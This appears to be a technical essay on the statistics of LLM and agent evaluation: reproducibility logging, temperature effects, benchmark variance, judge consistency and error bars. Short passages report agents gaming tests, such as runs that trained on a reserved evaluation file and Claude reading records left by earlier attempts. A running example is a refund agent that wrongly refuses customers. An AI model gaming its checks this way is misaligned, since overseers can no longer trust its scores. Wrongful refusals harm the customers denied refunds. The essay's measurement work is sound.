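| The complete input as the model received it, as far as it is visible, with hidden preamble, tool descriptions and retrieved documents | The prompt changed, for example through a new date |
| Model name requested, name and fingerprint returned, and time; for open weights, a checksum (a short code computed from the files) | The provider replaced or redirected the model |
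| Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, length limit and reasoning level, with any errors or warnings | The sampler made a different draw |
| Server software and version, GPU type and number, number format, deterministic mode on or off | Numerical noise |
| Output tokens before any processing, their probabilities, and the reason for stopping | The point where the answers parted, or a classifier's refusal |
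| Every tool result with its time, all retries and timeouts, and the version of the code that reads the model's commands | The environment changed, or the software read the same text differently |

Suppose run 217 ended in a refusal in March, but in April the same seed leads to a refund. The evaluator first compares the inputs. If they match, she finds the first token where the answers differ and looks up its probability in both logs. If the probabilities are almost the same, the random number probably fell close to the boundary between two tokens, and rounding is enough to explain the change. If the token that led to the refusal fell from 5% to 0.1% after identical text, its score relative to the alternatives dropped by about 4, some thirty times the rounding step of 0.125 in the earlier example. A change in the model or its hidden input is then a much more likely cause than rounding.

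Even a full log may not be enough to resume a conversation halfway through. On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a passage of thinking, or a linked account, reuse it. If a second laboratory replays the transcript, the interface drops the thinking and continues without an error. The model then lacks its earlier reasoning, so a different outcome would be weak evidence about whether the first result was sound.

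### What a repeatable test can hide

Consider a simplified agent that names its action with one token. At temperature 1 it pays with probability 95% and refuses with probability 5%. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so the probability of refusal becomes

p_T = 0.05^(1/T) / (0.05^(1/T) + 0.95^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.0025 and 0.9025, and 0.0025 / 0.905 is about 0.28%.

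| Setting | Chance of refusal | Expected in 400 runs | Expected in a million claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 20 | 50,000 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.5% | 6 | 14,700 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.28% | 1 | 2,800 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.0008% | 0.003 | 8 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the shop runs the agent at temperature 1, a test at 0.5 underestimates the number of wrongly refused customers by a factor of 18. With greedy decoding, the evaluator would find none, however often they repeated the test.

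Greedy decoding can also exaggerate how often an agent takes an action. Suppose an agent has a 40% probability of refusing and a 30% probability of taking each of two acceptable actions. It acts acceptably in about 60% of sampled runs, but under greedy decoding it refuses every time. When an action depends on a long chain of reasoning, the effect of temperature is harder to predict, because each early token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. The only safe way to learn how often the agent takes an action in service is to test it at the temperature used there.

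### The dispute over deterministic evaluation

*Stochastic CHAOS*, published in January 2026, argues more generally that checking only one fixed answer per prompt misses both rare dangerous answers and correct solutions that the model reaches only through less probable lines of reasoning.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means getting exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the outputs may differ but their frequencies stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning or outcome stays the same. The paper recommends that evaluators aim for the last two, and accepts bitwise determinism for debugging and for regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

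One of the paper's experiments ran 17 models on four older tests of language understanding. The researchers reworded the questions without changing the correct answers, then divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. They did this once with a single greedy answer per question and once with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Claude's ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with voting. Most other models also had higher ratios with voting.

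This evidence is weaker than it looks because a vote over ten answers removes many chance errors, so the comparison mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of voting. Comparing the single greedy answer with a single sampled answer per question would have been fairer. The result also counts against the paper's claim that deterministic testing makes models look more robust than they are, since the greedy answers made them look more fragile here. The argument about rare harmful answers does not depend on this experiment, because it follows from the mathematics of temperature.

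But that argument counts against greedy decoding, which repeatability does not require. *Stochastic CHAOS* includes "no sampling" in its definition of bitwise determinism, but vLLM's examples use its deterministic mode with a temperature of 0.7. An evaluator who runs seeds 1 to 400 at temperature 1 sees the 5% refusal rate, and a colleague who repeats the test on the same setup gets refusals on the same seeds.

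This reply answers only part of the objection. Running the same 400 seeds again adds no information about the model. Developers who adjust the agent until those 400 runs contain no refusals may have fixed only those runs, so the final test needs new seeds. Changing the seed also tests only one wording of the complaint, and a customer who phrases it differently may face a different refusal rate. If an interface offers no working seed, the evaluator can achieve only distributional reproducibility, which means that a second set of 400 runs should give a similar number of refusals, but she cannot reproduce any particular run.

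## Variation from agents, test environments and graders

A working seed reproduces only the model's own choices. An agent's result also depends on the tools it uses and on the judge that labels the run. If the order database responds promptly in March but times out in April, the two runs with seed 217 will differ from the second step onwards, even though the model and the sampler have not changed.

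### How small differences grow

Each tool result is added to the text that the model reads next, so an early difference in an agent's run can change what information it receives. The effects may appear only many steps later.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record invoices for a company. It filled in a form incorrectly, which created a customer record for the company's contact person instead of the company, then attached the invoices and the payment to that record. Creating the right record was worth 1 of the task's 33 points, but the agent lost 10 because later checks looked for invoices under the company's name.

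An agent may make such a mistake in one run but not in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 (out of 1) in three runs of the same personnel task. Shi and colleagues rule out the environment because they reset the software to an identical state before each run. But a reset doesn't control loading times during the run, so it doesn't entirely rule out the environment. They suggest that an agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may have too few left to finish, which is still plausible.

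Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent passes each of 12 checkpoints with an independent probability of 95%, it passes all 12 in only 54% of runs, so repeated runs split almost evenly between success and failure.

### Ten runs of the same coding test

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software. An agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. The study combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination both at the model's recommended temperature and with greedy decoding. Running each of these 12 configurations ten times gave 60,000 attempts.

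The table shows the mean percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
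| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran each test once could have reported any score between the best and the worst, and could have mistaken a lucky run for an improvement of two or three points.

Greedy decoding did not make the scores steadier. Their standard deviation under greedy decoding exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six cases and was never lower than at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so these results don't show that greedy decoding is noisier. Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other.

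Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 with greedy decoding. In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

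The example shows how a difference in wording can lead to a different command, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. The runs had many later chances to diverge, and pairs that end the same way also diverge early. Testing the claim would require continuing many runs from each wording and comparing the success rates.

The study also calculates how many runs a comparison of two agents needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference in their mean scores, each agent needs about

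n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Across the range of σ in the table, the requirement for 1 point runs from 8 to 51. These figures cover variation between runs on the same 500 problems, and leave out the uncertainty from having chosen those problems.

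Scores vary more between runs on tests with fewer tasks. When *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one model twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most tests, but by about 11 points on a test with only 50 tasks.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has the same average score as one with a 50% chance on every task. The two differ on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For the first agent, both measures equal 50% at any k. For the second, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

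Suppose an agent has succeeded in c of m runs of a task. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas look at every group of k runs that one could pick from the m. Pass^k is the share of groups with no failure, and pass@k is the share with at least one success. For a test with many tasks, the evaluator averages the results over the tasks.

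Ten runs contain 252 possible groups of five. If seven of the runs succeeded, 21 of these groups contain only successes, so pass^5 is 21/252, or about 8%. Only three runs failed, so every group of five contains at least one success and pass@5 is 100%. Five new attempts could still all fail, which would happen in about one of every 400 sets of five if the agent's true success rate is 70%.

Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 17%, twice the formula's estimate. This shortcut overestimates on average, because a chance error that raises the observed rate changes its fifth power more than an equal error that lowers it. The formula avoids this bias, but its estimate for a single task is still very uncertain. It gives 22% with 8 successes instead of 7, and 2% with 6.

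For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of problems that the agent is expected to solve in some of five runs and fail in others. Yet its total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because gains on some problems offset losses on others. The study's largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5, 24.9 points, occurred with greedy decoding.

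Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect reliable behaviour every time. The refund agent is the second kind. If it handles 95% of claims acceptably, it handles 20 in a row acceptably only 36% of the time. An evaluator looking for harmful behaviour can also count the harm as the "success", and pass@k is then the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs.

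### One task, 52 times

A team that wants an agent for one job needs to know how much results vary on that job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. The researchers paired three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The original program scored 0.715.

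The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons. Reliably detecting the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, by essentially the same formula as in the SWE-bench study. Replacing one model with a larger one brought a clearer gain, but the smaller model still won 28% of comparisons between single runs.

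Very little of this variation came from the scoring. In the cases checked, retraining a finished predictor from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002. But the models ran on hosted services, so changes by the providers may account for some of the variation.

In 10 of the 312 runs, the finished program broke the rules on data. Five trained their predictor on a labelled file reserved for evaluation, and five used information from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Treating them as lucky outliers would have hidden this difference in the agents' behaviour, which only an inspection of the code revealed. A behaviour that occurs in about 3% of runs is also absent from roughly nine in ten three-run tests.

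### Failures that come from the environment

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks such as building an operating system kernel. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, tested one Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. These ranged from 1×, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, to no cap at all.

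| Change in the limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up by almost 4 points |
| From 1× to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3×, the extra memory mostly prevented spurious failures, in which a brief rise in memory use stopped the container. Scores hardly moved because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so preventing crashes cannot explain the whole gain. The agent could also use approaches that need more memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up a small memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed whether the limit is small or large.

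No resource limit is therefore neutral, because tight limits favour economical agents and loose limits favour agents that use whatever is available. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises being sceptical of differences below 3 points between agents tested on unmatched setups. The effect of extra resources varies by test. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

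Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Its new numbering scheme distinguishes changes to the agent's environment, which require rerunning the agents, from changes to the grader, which require only regrading the saved attempts.

Runs can also affect one another. If the refund agent pays a claim in run 1 and nobody resets the order database, the agent in run 2 finds that the customer already has the money and rightly refuses to pay again. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left by earlier attempts. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment.

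A reset does not prevent slow pages and server errors. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, lists these among the reasons two runs can have nearly the same total score but differ on many individual tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) removes them by using a simulated clock and a seed for every random event in the environment. Eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation, and most of those eight required the agent to act before a deadline or under a limit on requests. The paper attributes this variation to the agent's strategy. The controls rule out the environment as the cause, but numerical noise on the model's server could still have started the differences.

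For the refund agent, the evaluator can save the database's responses and replay them whenever a later run makes the same request. If refusals disappear when every lookup succeeds, the timeouts probably caused them. She should still run some tests with realistic timeouts.

### Regrading the same answers

To measure how often a judge disagrees with itself, the evaluator saves the transcripts and has the judge label each one several times with the same instructions. Because the transcripts are fixed, any change in the labels comes from the judge or the server running it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three gradings at temperature 0. They also switch off response caching, because a stored answer would look like perfect agreement. If the judge runs at another temperature in the real test, the evaluator should repeat the check at that temperature.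 Earlier studies they cite found that judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Suppose the judge labels each of the 400 refund transcripts three times. It finds no refusal in 376 of them every time and a refusal in 14 every time. The other 10 get mixed labels, five with one "refusal" and five with two. The judge is consistent on 97.5% of all the transcripts, but on only 14 of the 24 that it ever labels a refusal.

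When a behaviour is rare, a judge can agree with itself most of the time just by usually answering "no refusal". Cohen's kappa and similar measures correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, two gradings of the same transcript agree 98.3% of the time. Since 4.75% of all labels are "refusal", they would agree 91.0% of the time by chance (0.0475² + 0.9525²). The agreement corrected for chance is therefore about 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That passes the common threshold of 0.8, but the number of refusals is still uncertain by up to ten, so the evaluator should read the ten transcripts on which the gradings disagree.

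Model judges are often less consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models grade the same chatbot answers three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51. How consistent a judge appears also depends on the measure. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses scores from 0 to 100 and reports how many answers receive exactly the same score three times. By that standard, scores of 71, 72 and 71 are inconsistent, even if the evaluator only needs to know whether an answer scored above 50.

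Regrading also shows how much of the variation between complete runs could come from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, repeated the whole test three times and separately regraded one set of transcripts three times. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation was 1.21 points across complete runs and 0.95 across regradings. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, which leaves a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points, for everything except the judge. For Kimi 2.6, the standard deviations were 0.70 and 0.79, so the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repetitions are too few to divide up the variation reliably, but the judge's share was not negligible for either model.

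Replacing the judge had a much larger effect. *MM-ToolSandBox* graded the same transcripts with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and with Qwen 3.5. Success rates were 3 to 12 points higher with Qwen as the judge, depending on the agent, though the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Regrading with one judge would never reveal such a difference, because it detects only errors that vary. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case when they had Qwen 3 8B choose the better of two answers. Its repeated judgments agreed almost perfectly, at 0.992, but it tended to favor one position, choosing it about 69% of the time when both orders were tested.

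Graders written as ordinary code usually repeat their verdicts exactly, including the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the test and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Similarly, a judge that always labels a polite request for a receipt as a refusal has perfect self-agreement. To find that error, the evaluator has to compare the judge's labels with those of people who have read the transcripts. She can then use the comparison to correct the count of refusals.

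## Choosing the number of runs and reporting the error

Even with a reliable judge and a fresh environment for every run, a test score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently on another run (prediction noise), and the test includes only a sample of the possible questions (data noise). Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the standard statistics of experiments to language model tests, and much of current practice comes from it.

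### How the two kinds of noise add up

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Across runs, the score on that question has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and is largest, at 0.25, when p_i is 0.5. The average of these variances over all questions is the prediction variance.

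Some questions are harder than others, so the probabilities themselves differ. Their variance across questions is the data variance. If a is the average of the probabilities and q the average of their squares, then

prediction variance = a − q

data variance = q − a²

total variance = a − a² = a(1 − a)

The total variance depends only on the accuracy, and at 60% accuracy it is 0.24. All of it is data variance if the model solves the same 60% of the questions every time, and all of it is prediction variance if the model has a 60% chance of solving each question.

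If the evaluator asks N questions K times each and averages the answers, the standard error (SE) is

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

The standard error is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with new questions of the same kind. In a large test, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

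The table shows the result for 500 questions, an accuracy of 60%, a data variance of 0.14 and a prediction variance of 0.10.

| Runs per question | SE for similar questions (points) | SE for these 500 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 0 |

Increasing the number of runs per question, K, reduces only the prediction variance, so with 500 questions the standard error for similar questions never falls below 1.67 points. Increasing the number of questions, N, reduces both parts of the variance. Asking 5,000 questions once takes as many answers as asking 500 questions ten times, but it gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.7.

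The last column leaves out the data variance. It applies when the evaluator cares only about these 500 questions, for example when checking whether an update has changed the model's performance on them. With the questions fixed, single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

Two runs are enough to estimate both variances. Suppose the model gets 250 of the 500 questions right both times, 150 wrong both times and 100 right only once. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), so the prediction variance is half the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate here is 20%, which gives a prediction variance of 0.10. The average scores per question are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.19. That variance includes half the prediction variance, because each average comes from two answers. Subtracting 0.05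 leaves a data variance of 0.14.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found this correction essential for comparing similar models. Without it, estimates from five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

Evaluators often use a simpler measure of prediction noise, the standard deviation of a few total scores, but this wastes most of the information. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate is about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. However, the question-by-question method assumes that chance errors on different questions are independent. If a server update or a hidden date shifts many answers in the same run, only the total scores will show it, so both estimates are worth calculating.

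### When extra runs are worth their cost

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little prediction noise to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the example of 500 questions, it would narrow them by 24%.

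They also checked the effect of treating all the answers as independent. With five runs per problem, the resulting intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

These results come from a temperature of 0.3. At higher temperatures, prediction noise is usually larger, so repeating the test can remove more noise. On a test of code reasoning, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

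Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to make a score more precise. In Miller's example, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, which raises the data variance to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

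If new questions cost nothing to write, the best plan is to ask as many as possible once each. If they are expensive, some repetition pays. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per question that minimises the error for a fixed budget:

K = √((prediction variance / data variance) × (cost of a new question / cost of one answer))

If a question costs 50 times as much as an answer, the formula gives √(0.714 × 50), or about six runs, for the variances in the example. At least two runs are useful even when the formula gives one, because a single run cannot separate the two kinds of noise.

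The refund test is an extreme case, with 400 runs of a single complaint. Its 5% refusal rate has a standard error of 1.1 points for that complaint, but the test doesn't show how often the agent would refuse other complaints. If refusal rates average 5% across all complaints, with a standard deviation of 10 points, then 400 runs of one complaint estimate that average with a standard error of 10 points. The standard error falls to 1.9 points with ten runs each of 40 complaints, and to 1.1 points with one run each of 400 complaints. Many runs of one complaint are still the right choice for finding out why the agent refuses it.

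### Related questions and single judges

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 complaints are rewordings of ten originals, the test holds much less information than it appears to. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals for the second test contained the correct score only 51% of the time. The correlation was 0.74, so the formula predicts that the second standard deviation would be 2.8 times the first.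 It was actually 3.5 times as large, partly because the test with 100 templates used up much of the limited supply of templates, which made it unusually precise.

Tasks from the same project are much less alike in SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test from the previous section, with a correlation of about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

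Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the results themselves. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The method needs many groups. When Qiu tried a similar correction that resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the correct score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. For tests with few groups, Qiu instead takes ρ from a pilot or from other models' published results.

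The choice of judge can add error that more questions or runs will not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 answers from a safety test. General differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

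### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most tests compare models, and giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the data noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is large if the models find the same questions hard. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question, then computes the standard error of those differences.

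Suppose two models each have the variances from the earlier example, and their success probabilities on the same 500 questions have a correlation of 0.8. The data variance of the difference is 0.14 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.056. Their chance errors are independent, so their prediction variances add up to 0.20. The standard error of the difference is then 2.3 points with one run and 1.2 points with ten. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions, it would be 3.1 points with one run and 2.4 points with ten.

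Wang works through the same comparison for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Averaging helps more after pairing because most of the remaining noise is prediction noise. Wang found this pattern across many tests and model pairs. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

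This explains why Wang recommends averaging over runs while Zhou and colleagues find little benefit in it. Their limit of 23% applies to one model's score, which includes all the data noise. But some tests are too small even with pairing and averaging. Using paired comparisons and five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

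*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, explains that questions two models both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. With one run per model, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d / N), where N is the number of questions and d is the share that only one model gets right. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point if d is 5% and 2.2 points if d is 25%.

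Separate test reports rarely include answers to individual questions, so a reader may have only the total scores. For these cases, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score, √(a(1 − a) / N), as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference between two models, where a is accuracy and N is the number of questions. This rule of thumb applies when the models have similar accuracy and each was run once. In the worked example, it gives 2.2 points, compared with 2.3 from the full calculation.

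Averaging over many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will distinguish them. The evaluator still has to decide whether a difference of one percentage point matters.

### How small a difference a test can detect

The HumanEval thresholds are 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. Replacing 1.96 with the 2.8 from the previous section's formula raises the 11% in the table to about 15%.

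Averaging n runs divides the prediction error by √n. Detecting a difference half as large means halving the error, which takes four times as many runs. For example, suppose two models answer the same 500 questions and each model's score varies by 1.4 points between runs. Detecting a 1-point difference between them takes 32 runs of each model, and detecting a half-point difference takes 126.

Those numbers apply only to the 500 questions. When the results are generalized to similar questions, the data noise in the paired example leaves a standard error of 1.06 points even with unlimited runs. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is then about 3 points, so detecting a 2-point difference requires more questions. With the same number of runs per question, halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many questions.

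Miller gives an example with 198 questions, in which ten answers per question instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The calculation uses a data variance of 1/9 for the difference, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, and the results are then 12.9 and 6.8.)

The same limit applies when the unit is something other than a question. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied agents that revise the program connecting them to their tools. It followed 27 lineages, each a separate series of revisions, and the smallest average improvement it could detect was about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeat tests of every version would have reduced this only to about 5.9. Testing each version ten times instead of once would have cost an extra $145,000. Using 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total and, by the same kind of calculation, would make an improvement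 of about 3 points detectable.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many shared questions a test would need to detect a gap of the size observed, and a reader can do the same for a published gap. If the two models in the worked example scored 2 points apart in one run each, the test would need about 5,000 questions, ten times as many as it has. The test would be too small to settle the ranking, though the ranking may still be right.

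### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) names the two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the fixed questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on all the questions the test could have included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

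The same average can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the error bars differ. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the worked example, a 2-point gap after ten runs is more than three standard errors for the 500 questions (one standard error is 0.63 points), but only 1.6 standard errors for similar questions. This result supports the claim that one model did better on this test, but not yet that it is better at this kind of task.

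The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width along with the models' abilities. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 leading language models on three tests. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averages but had narrower intervals.

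Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. According to NIST, their answers to any one question were more consistent in the penguin set than in the fallacy set, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more answers should therefore add questions to the penguin set, while repeated runs would help more with the fallacy set.

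The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each question, as in the programming test of Zhou and colleagues, a bell curve may poorly describe how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators should check the fit before relying on these intervals.

### Small tests

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests. Repeated runs do not remove the problem, because they do not increase the number of different questions.

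Suppose an agent solves 18 of 20 tasks in one run. The usual formula gives 90% plus or minus 13 points, which extends to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, which contains the true success rates that would make 18 successes unsurprising, extends from 70% to 97%. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, so it is useless for behaviours that never appear in a test.

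Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a stated range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the results. Most of their simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage because the true accuracies came from the distribution it assumed. With other distributions, it still generally did at least as well as the usual formula.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK's AI Security Institute for small tests with a more complicated structure. It is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars. The software fits hierarchical models, in which questions belong to topics and topics belong to broader fields. The estimate for one group then draws partly on the results of related groups, which is called partial pooling.

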